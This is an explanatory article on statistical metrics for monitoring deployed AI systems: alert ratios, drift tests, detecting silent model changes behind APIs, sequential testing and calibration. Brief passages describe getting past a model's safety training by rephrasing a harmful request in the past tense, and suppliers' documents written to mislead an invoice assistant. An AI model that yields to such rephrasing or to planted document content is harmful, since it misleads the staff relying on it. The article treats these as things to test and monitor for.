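# Choosing behavioural metrics for deployed AI systems by use case

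## What can be measured about an AI system once it is in use?

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves after release, while people rely on it for real decisions. Such systems range from risk scores, which turn a patient's readings into one number, to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. As with any software, engineers track response times, outages and cost, but finding out whether the outputs are any good is harder.

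A *behavioural metric* is a number that an operator computes from a system's inputs and outputs, without looking inside the model. Examples include the share of patients who trigger an alert each week and the share of events forecast with 70% probability that actually occur. The metric becomes a *signal* when someone treats it as evidence that a particular failure is or is not happening.

### Why a score from before release is not enough

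Before release, developers rely mostly on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The score is usually the share of tasks the system gets right. Developers can compare two systems on the same benchmark, and wrong answers harm nobody. But the score describes the system under test conditions, which no longer apply once it is released.

An AI system's inputs change once it is in use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual causes in hospitals: a different mix of patients, new equipment, revised clinical practice and new patterns of disease. Any of these can make a relationship that a model learned in training weaker or wrong.

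Outputs also vary because most language models pick each word partly at random. The same request can produce different answers, so a test that records one answer per question misses this variation. Small changes in wording add to it, and no test set covers every phrasing that users will come up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites work in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

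How well people do when using a system can also be measured. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did, with 1.76 times the odds of identifying one.

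The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words; one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got a suggestion to lie down in a dark room. Scores on matched exam questions were largely uncorrelated with these failures, and tests with simulated patients predicted them only weakly. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now several generations old, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. Testing only the model is still a measurement mistake, because it leaves out the user's side of the interaction, where most of the failures in this study occurred.

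### Three running cases

Three uses will serve as examples throughout.

A hospital triage score estimates each patient's risk of a dangerous condition from their vital signs and test results. If the score reaches a set value, called the *threshold*, a nurse or doctor sees the patient sooner.

A forecasting system takes a question about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and gives a probability. Its users act on that probability, and they learn the outcome weeks or years later.

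An assistant built on a language model reads outside documents (emails from suppliers, web pages, uploaded files) and advises staff on decisions such as whether to pay an invoice. Those documents are *untrusted inputs* because some of the people who write them may want to mislead the assistant.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Success and failure are simplest to define for the triage score, since each patient either triggers an alert or does not, and either has the condition or does not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports figures for a score of this type. The study covers 31,951 hospital stays and a score that triggered an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whenever it reached 25. The counts inside the table were calculated from the study's totals and rates, so rounding may have changed some of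 them by about fifteen.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 (true positives) | 3,832 (false positives) | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 (false negatives) | 27,070 (true negatives) | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Four ratios come out of this table:

- The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the condition is present: 1,049 / 31,951 = 3.3%.
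- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition who get an alert: 650 / 1,049 = 62%.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition who get no alert: 27,070 / 30,902 = 87.6%.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct: 650 / 4,482 = 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. The score classifies 86.8% of stays correctly, while a rule that never raised an alert would classify 96.7% correctly but miss every case of sepsis.

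The base rate does a lot of quiet work in these numbers. Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as generally stable for a given test. (They can still move, for example if patients start arriving at an earlier and milder stage.) PPV mixes the two columns, so it depends on how many sick people there are to find. With sensitivity $se$, specificity $sp$ and base rate $p$,

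$$\text{PPV} = \frac{se \cdot p}{se \cdot p + (1 - sp)(1 - p)}.$$

If the same score is used with the same sensitivity and specificity in an intensive care ward where 20% of patients have sepsis, its PPV rises to about 56%. On a ward where 1% have it, PPV falls to about 5%, and staff see about twenty false alerts for each true one. This is one reason to distrust a PPV from a pre-release test. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that researchers often set the base rate themselves when they choose how many sick and healthy people to include.

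All four counts also depend on the threshold. A hospital that lowers it from 25 will catch more sepsis and raise more false alerts. To judge the score apart from any one threshold, analysts plot sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve. The result is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a handy second meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half,

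$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_+ = s_-).$$

Suppose two patients with sepsis score 40 and 10, and three without it score 20, 8 and 5. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The sepsis score had an AUROC of 0.86, so it *discriminates* fairly well, meaning that it usually ranks positive cases above negative ones. It still produces six false alerts for each true one. AUROC does not account for the base rate or the alert threshold, but both affect the proportion of false alerts a nurse has to answer.

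### When the right answer arrives

To fill in the table, an operator needs to know which patients had sepsis. This is the *ground truth*, the correct answer or actual outcome against which an operator checks an output. After release, Dolin and colleagues write, it is "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The metrics an operator can compute depend on when the ground truth arrives and which cases it covers.

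Sometimes an assistant's response can be scored almost immediately. For example, when a security team gives the assistant a misleading invoice as a test, the team already knows the right response and can score the actual one within seconds.

Results for the forecasting system come late. A forecast about an election eight months away can't be scored until the election, and by then the operator may have replaced the model that made it. Early results can also mislead. If the question is whether something will happen by December, the forecast can be scored in March if the event has happened by then, but otherwise it usually can't be scored until December, so early results overrepresent events that happened.

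The hospital may have ground truth for only some patients. If doctors order the confirming tests only after an alert, the hospital knows the top row of the table and can compute PPV. It knows only the total of the bottom row, so it cannot compute sensitivity, specificity, the base rate or AUROC, and a score that misses most cases of sepsis could appear to work well. The hospital can address this by testing a random sample of the patients without alerts, but the sample must be large when misses are rare. In the sepsis figures, a sample of 500 such stays would contain about seven missed cases, and chance could easily make it three or twelve.

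Acting on an output can also make it harder to tell whether the output was correct. If a nurse responds to an alert with early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show a false positive even though the alert helped prevent the illness. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning in practice, identifies this as a particular problem in clinical settings. It also describes a partial solution for when the correct answers are missing. Coombs and colleagues used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, compared them with an imaging system's predictions, and had local staff inspect the disagreements.

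Such substitute labels also contain errors, which have a larger effect when the base rate is low. If a labelling method wrongly marked 5% of the stays without sepsis in the table above as sepsis, it would create about 1,545 false cases, more than the 1,049 real ones.

Sometimes the operator never learns the correct answer. Experts may disagree on whether the assistant's advice was sound, and a forged document that fooled both the assistant and the member of staff may leave no trace in the records. The operator must then use metrics that need no ground truth, or create test cases where the answer is known.

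### Five kinds of signal

The signals that matter most for these three uses fall into five kinds:

- *Distributional drift* is a change over time in the inputs, outputs or outcomes, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, compared with a reference period or *baseline*.
- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 70%, 70% turn out true.
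- *Confidence coherence* is agreement of a system's confidence statements with one another, under the rules of probability and under rewording of the question.
- *Fairness measures* compare error rates, or the benefits of the system, between groups of people.
- *Behaviour under adversarial pressure* is how the system responds when someone deliberately tries to make it go wrong.

Behavioural metrics differ widely in how much ground truth they need. An operator can check inputs for drift, or statements for coherence, from the first day, before any outcomes are known. Calibration can be measured only once outcomes are known, and so can most fairness measures, which also require a record of who belongs to which group. Without that record, as Dolin and colleagues note, an average can hide a decline among some patients. In tests with planted attacks, the right answers are known in advance, but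 the tests cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025), a European document, gives a similar list. Its reliability heading covers performance on familiar and slightly altered data, the ability to spot unfamiliar data, calibration, and robustness to hostile inputs. The document treats bias between groups as a separate property and does not list confidence coherence.

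### What practitioners find hard

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the whole field as NIST AI 800-4. For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops from the spring of 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff, and on 87 papers. They sorted remarks and excerpts into six categories of monitoring:

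| Category | What the operator wants to know |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it meet the relevant laws, standards and directives? |
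| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

Drift, calibration and confidence coherence fit under functionality, and adversarial pressure fits under security. Fairness has no category of its own, but a workshop question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others appears under large-scale impacts.

The evidence consists of what practitioners reported and what authors wrote, so it can show which problems people recognise but not how often each one causes harm. The difficulties with functionality include missing ground truth, detecting drift, and choosing baselines and thresholds. Monitoring seems to be uncommon in practice. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

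Rao and colleagues also report that monitoring is specific to the use case, which is a barrier across all six categories. One workshop participant complained that the lack of a standard logic for generating metrics "prevents us from building easy platform capabilities for monitoring". The three running cases illustrate the problem. A dashboard built around PPV suits the triage score. The forecasting system raises no alerts, so the same dashboard would not work there until someone chose a probability at which to act. For the invoice assistant, someone would have to judge each piece of advice, which may never happen. A supplier can sell every customer the same tools for logging and storage, but someone who knows the use case still has to decide what to compute from the logs.

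## When does a change in the data mean the system has got worse?

Comparing this month's inputs with last year's can show that the data have drifted. Whether the system now makes more mistakes depends on which part of the data changed.

### Which part of the data changed

Write $X$ for the inputs, such as a patient's vital signs, and $Y$ for the outcome, such as sepsis or no sepsis. The joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ describes how often each combination occurs, and it factors in two ways:

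$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

Here $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of an outcome given the inputs, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the spread of inputs among cases with a given outcome. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical systems degrade, use these factors to define three types of drift:

| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
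|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A model trained on elderly patients starts serving younger ones |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | An outbreak makes the disease more common |
| Concept drift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | New guidelines change which patients count as having the disease |

Real changes are rarely this simple. An outbreak changes the inputs, because more patients arrive with a fever, and it also makes disease more likely for any given set of readings.

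Drift can even make a system's alerts more reliable. In the earlier example of the sepsis score in an intensive care ward, only the base rate rose (label shift), and PPV rose with it.

Covariate shift can make a model perform worse even when the relation between inputs and outcomes holds, because the model has only an approximation of that relation, which tends to be less accurate where training examples were scarce. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that every fraud detection model it tested declined steadily across four time windows, with no significant change in $P(Y \mid X)$. A test can miss a real change, so this doesn't prove that the relation held, but it is consistent with the idea that new inputs alone can make a model perform worse.

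### When the provider changes the model

In a fourth case, the model changes while the world stays the same. The invoice assistant may depend on a language model that another company serves through an API, an interface for sending requests over a network. That company can retrain the model, compress it to save money or route requests to a faulty server, all under the same model name.

Everyday requests are a poor way to notice a change in the system because they differ from one day to the next. If the operator sends the same prompt repeatedly, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or from the software and hardware running it. The operator still has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions months later, but some of those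 answers might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the questions the same day.

Token probabilities allow a finer comparison. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each one a model served by a particular provider, and kept this up for more than four months. They asked for a single token each time. The log probabilities fluctuated even without a change, partly because servers process requests in varying batches, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent windows of 24 requests:

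$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two windows and $n$ is the number of tokens. They flagged a change when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and stood at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. There was no ground truth. Of the four providers whose responses the researchers describe, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

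In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) worked from the output text alone, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. They set the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero, so that the model should always pick its top token. For some prompts, two tokens are almost tied for first place, and the answer flips between them when the prompt is repeated. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the answers stops appearing.

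The researchers looked for five such prompts per endpoint, collected 50 reference answers to each, and then collected three more a day for 23 days. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three daily answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen for all five prompts on the same day only about once in a thousand days. The method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The researchers cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 as a reason for outside checks. Those bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

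A difference in output does not prove that the provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that output also depends on temperatures, default instructions and other settings that providers choose, usually without documenting them. A passed test does not certify the service either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that such a test covers only the samples it compared. None of these methods shows whether a change is an improvement or a decline, so after detecting one, the operator of the invoice assistant would need to rerun test invoices with known correct answers.

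### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

For everyday inputs, a common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The operator sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin now, $a_i$, with the expected share from the baseline, $e_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Suppose that 70% of triage patients were under 65 in the baseline year and 30% were older, and that the split is now even. Then

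$$\text{PSI} = (0.5 - 0.7)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + (0.5 - 0.3)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.067 + 0.102 \approx 0.17.$$

Both terms are positive because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one bin can't cancel a rise in another. The index is zero when the shares match. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a preprint on fraud models, reports that financial firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, and that this threshold has no theoretical grounding or known error rate. In the example, the older group has grown from 30% to 50% of patients and the index is still below 0.2. At 52%, it would be just over. The choice of bins also matters, because PSI misses any change within a bin.

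PSI makes no allowance for chance, which can produce large values in small samples. A *two-sample test* does. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. This is the *p-value*, and by convention a p-value below 5% counts as statistically significant. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves,

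$$D = \max_x |F_0(x) - F_1(x)|,$$

where $F_0(x)$ and $F_1(x)$ are the shares of baseline and current values at or below $x$. In the age example the gap at 65 is 0.2, so $D$ is at least that.

A large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. With $n$ cases in each period, $D$ is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.19 for 100 patients, 0.061 for 1,000 and 0.0019 for a million. Suppose heart rates have a standard deviation of 20 beats a minute and new equipment reads 0.2 beats too high. For bell-shaped data, this shift produces a gap of about 0.004, which is far below the significance limit with 1,000 patients but twice the limit with a million. The difference is real but too small to matter to a nurse, so a busy service should look at the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

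The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one number at a time. For text, or for many measurements taken together, analysts can use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It needs a *kernel*, a function $k$ that scores how similar two items are. In the squared form that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use,

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)],$$

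where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the baseline and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the current data. If $k$ is 1 for two patients in the same age group and 0 otherwise, the example gives $0.58 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.08$. To see whether chance could explain that value, the analyst pools the two samples, shuffles them into two new groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

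The choice of kernel determines what counts as a difference. If $k$ compares only whether two answers pass an automatic check, the test detects changes in accuracy but not in wording. Gao and colleagues got better sensitivity from a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test caught the typical compressed or watermarked version of a model in about three trials out of four (a median power of 77.4%). In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints as different from Meta's published Llama models, but it could not show whether those endpoints gave worse answers.

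### Do drift measures track errors?

If the hospital renumbered its wards, PSI for the ward code, which is a monitored input, would rise sharply. The triage score gives the ward code no weight, so every patient would get the same score as before and accuracy would not change. An operator who retrained the model in response would be wasting money.

A more serious problem is that a system can get worse while its inputs stay the same. Suppose a new strain of bacteria makes sepsis more likely for a given set of readings, but the mix of readings doesn't change. The model is fixed, so the distribution of its scores doesn't change either. Any measure that uses only inputs and scores will then raise an alarm no more often than it would by chance. A better statistic computed from the same data can't help, because only the outcomes have changed.

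Solozobov tested both situations on 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day windows. In one version he added growing amounts of noise to three inputs. In another he left the inputs unchanged and relabelled a growing share of the fraud as legitimate. Three label-free monitors tracked the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty. He measured performance by F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity as $2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity} / (\text{PPV} + \text{sensitivity})$.

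| Change introduced | Windows flagged | F1, first window | F1, fifth window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison) | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Fraud relabelled, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The monitors flagged the first window with noisy inputs even though F1 had hardly moved, but they missed a collapse in F1 when fraud was relabelled. The miss was certain in advance because the inputs and the model were identical to those in the comparison run. The relabelling also cut the fraud rate to 0.2% by the fifth window, so F1 fell partly because there was less fraud to find.

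The perfect detection rate for noisy inputs makes the monitors look better than they are. Solozobov counted a window as flagged when its combined monitoring score fell more than 0.05 below the score for the same window without the added noise, but an operator would have no noise-free copy of that month's data to compare with.

*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) correlates the quality of drift detectors with the accuracy of a classifier that was rebuilt each time a detector signalled a change. The strongest correlation was between more missed changes and lower accuracy. But higher accuracy also went with more false alarms, probably because an unnecessary rebuild did little harm in the experiment. In a hospital, where each rebuild needs checking and approval, choosing a detector by accuracy alone could be very expensive.

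Label-free measures can mislead in language models too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed recorded sessions, switching from fresh prompts to prompts that included the earlier conversation. After the switch, accuracy fell but two label-free quality metrics rose. For one of them, a later value was more likely to be higher than an earlier one than to be lower, by 46 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and 42 in Llama-4 Scout. A consistency measure eventually fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but long after most of the accuracy had been lost. Both models are old and the analysis was retrospective, but it still clearly shows that a quality metric need not fall when answers get worse.

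*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, explains that tracking errors captures a drop in performance directly but needs labels, while comparing distributions works without labels but can flag shifts that don't matter. Drift measures are good for deciding where to look, but they are weak evidence of harm. A lack of alerts from a drift monitor is also no evidence that concept drift is absent.

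### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Some tools try to estimate performance before the outcomes arrive. Suppose a model gives four cases probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and predicts "yes" above 0.5. If the probabilities are right, its chances of being correct are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, which average to an expected accuracy of 75%. Other metrics can be estimated in the same way. For example, the three "yes" predictions should include 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 true positives, which gives an estimated PPV of 77%. Over thousands of cases, such estimates can be precise.

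The method assumes that the model is calibrated on the current cases. This assumption can hold under covariate shift if the probabilities are also right for the kinds of case that have become more common. It fails under concept drift, because the four probabilities stay the same when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The estimate therefore remains 75% whether the true accuracy is now 70% or 30%. Solozobov notes that these estimates are typically too high under concept drift, when operators most need them.

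Calibration can also worsen without an obvious break. Guan and colleagues describe research that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the observed rates. An operator who estimated accuracy from those probabilities would have got steadily worse estimates, with nothing in the estimates themselves to reveal the error.

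### Testing for a drop that matters

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat a change in the data and a drop in performance as two different hypotheses, each with its own test and a known error rate. The first test looks for any difference between the old and new distributions. The second uses a performance metric $M$, such as sensitivity, and a tolerance $\tau$ that the hospital sets in advance:

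$$H_0: M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{now}} \le \tau \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{now}} > \tau.$$

Large samples are now an advantage. If the tolerance is five percentage points and sensitivity has fallen by one, more data will not make the test raise an alarm more often than its usual false alarm rate.

Dolin and colleagues' procedure first tests the data for a shift. If there is one, the hospital tests performance, and if performance has dropped, it looks for the patients most affected and collects labels from them. This order makes sense when labels are expensive, but it only works if the first stage can find every harmful type of drift. A test on inputs alone would miss concept drift, so the performance test would never run. Their test for concept drift therefore includes the outcomes. They also suggest testing the inputs together with a marker for whether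 each prediction was correct, which can reveal errors concentrated in one group.

All of this needs a lot of ground truth. With 100 newly confirmed cases of sepsis, a measured sensitivity of 62% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. At the base rate in the earlier sepsis study, collecting those 100 cases takes about 3,000 hospital stays, each with a reliable diagnosis. Even then, the hospital could easily miss a five-point drop, so a test that finds no significant drop is weak evidence that sensitivity has held up unless the hospital also reports how large a drop it could have detected. Dolin and colleagues propose choosing the most informative cases for labelling, but present this as an open problem. Their position paper covers predictive models and leaves out language models.

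Fraud teams face a similar shortage because customers may take days or months to report a charge. Solozobov proposes a score for the evidence itself, which combines the share of cases with known outcomes, the age of the latest outcomes, the model's reliability and how closely current inputs match the baseline. The weight for age is $e^{-0.02t}$ after $t$ days, so it halves about every 35 days. In his simulation, the score falls below his minimum of 0.5 after about a month without new labels, even if nothing drifts. He chose the decay rate and the minimum himself, so the month is an illustration rather than a measured limit. His practical advice, which holds up better, is to check true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the organisation can tolerate.

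### Looking at the same signal again and again

When labels arrive a few at a time, operators are tempted to run the test every week. An ordinary test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single run. After 20 runs on independent samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

A *sequential test* allows repeated looks. Suppose staff check a random sample of the invoice assistant's advice, the operator accepts an error rate of up to 10%, and the worry is a rise to 20%. Start a running number $W$ at 1. For each wrong answer, multiply it by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and for each right answer multiply it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.89 \approx 1$, so $W$ has no tendency to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then gives

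$$P(W \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ = 5%, the alarm goes off when $W$ reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% no matter how often the operator looks or when the checking stops. Five errors in a row would raise $W$ from 1 to 32, enough to set off the alarm. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 70 checked answers on average.

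The test reacts more slowly after a long healthy period. After 200 checks with 20 errors, $W$ has shrunk to about 0.0007, and if the error rate then rises to 20%, the alarm takes around 230 further checks to trigger. The older *CUSUM chart* avoids this by resetting $W$ to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but it loses the lifetime guarantee. A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so its users set the threshold according to the average number of cases they want between false alarms. An operator watching dozens of signals also has to control false alarms across all of them. Neither method changes what the signal can detect, so a sequential test on patients' ages will miss concept drift just as a single test would.

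## When can a system's stated confidence be read as a probability?

An operator can estimate accuracy from a model's own probabilities only if those probabilities match what happens. A score $f$ is *calibrated* when, for every value $p$ that it produces,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p.$$

$Y = 1$ means that the patient has sepsis for the triage score, that the event occurs for the forecasting system, and that the advice is correct for the invoice assistant. A single case can't show whether 70% was the right number, so an operator has to check calibration on groups of cases.

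### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

When probabilities can take any value, hardly any two cases share one, so analysts sort them into bins. Suppose an operator knows the outcomes of 1,000 forecasts:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Events that occurred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 300 | 10% | 45 (15%) | 5 points |
| 20–40% | 200 | 30% | 70 (35%) | 5 points |
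| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 100 (50%) | 0 |
| 60–80% | 150 | 70% | 90 (60%) | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 150 | 90% | 120 (80%) | 10 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Here the points lie above the diagonal for low forecasts and below it for high forecasts, so the forecasts are too extreme.

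The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ their average forecast and $\bar y_b$ the observed frequency. In the example, ECE is 0.015 + 0.010 + 0 + 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

ECE depends on the bins. With all 1,000 forecasts in a single bin, the average forecast would be 43%, the observed frequency would be 42.5%, and ECE would fall to 0.005, because the forecasts that were too low would cancel those that were too high. The diagram can be just as sensitive to the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the diagrams differ drastically. The paper proposes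 using the data to choose the bins, by sorting the cases by forecast and merging neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises.

Small samples usually inflate expected calibration error (ECE). Chance moves the observed frequency in each bin away from the forecast, and because ECE uses absolute values, these errors add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated system with 200 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, ECE averages about 0.07. With 20,000 forecasts, it averages about 0.007.

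*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same bias in simulations based on real image classifiers, and less of it when each bin held the same number of cases. The paper also used ECE to choose among three ways of correcting the probabilities of ten models. The choice matched the one based on a more careful estimate for only three models, compared with seven when a less biased version of ECE was used. An ECE of 0.07 from 200 cases is therefore no evidence of a problem, and comparing two systems by ECE requires the same bins and similar numbers of cases.

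### What calibration leaves out

Suppose 30% of the events in a set of questions occur. System A gives 30% every time. System B gives 10% for half of the questions and 50% for the other half, and the events in each half occur at exactly the stated rate. Both systems have an ECE of zero, but A gives its users no way to tell a likely event from an unlikely one. AUROC measures this ability, called discrimination, and is 0.5 for A and 0.74 for B.

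The *Brier score* takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

System A scores $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. System B scores 0.09 on the 10% questions and 0.25 on the 50% questions, for an average of 0.17.

If the forecasts take only a few distinct values, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

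$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1 - \bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Here $p_k$ is a forecast value, $\bar y_k$ is how often the event occurs when the system gives that value, and $\bar y$ is the base rate. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the system separates cases with different event rates, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. System C in the table below splits the questions into the same two groups as B but gives them probabilities of 5% and 80% instead of 10% and 50%.

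| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C: 5% or 80% | 0.046 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.216 |

C ranks the questions exactly as well as B does, but its Brier score is slightly worse than A's. An operator who looked only at the Brier score might discard C in favour of A's constant confidence, even though relabelling C's two confidence values would turn it into B.

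Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that when every forecast has a different value, each case forms its own group, so the reliability term in the score's decomposition equals the whole score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by recalibrating the forecasts and counting the improvement in the score as miscalibration. Their decomposition works for any proper scoring rule.

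A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. To see that the Brier score is proper, let $q$ be that probability and $p$ the reported one. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The mean absolute error, $|p - y|$, fails this test. A forecaster who believes 30% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 30% but only 0.30 from reporting zero, so the rule rewards exaggeration. ECE alone is no safer as a target, since a system can reach zero by always giving the base rate.

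The *log score*, $-y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$, is also proper but penalises confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. If an event occurs after a forecast of 1%, the log score is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.980. After a forecast of 0.1%, the log score rises to 6.9 but the Brier score only to 0.998. If the forecast was zero, the log score is infinite. The heavier penalty suits uses in which false certainty is dangerous, but Lane warns that a single mislabelled outcome can dominate the average.

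### Calibrated for which cases?

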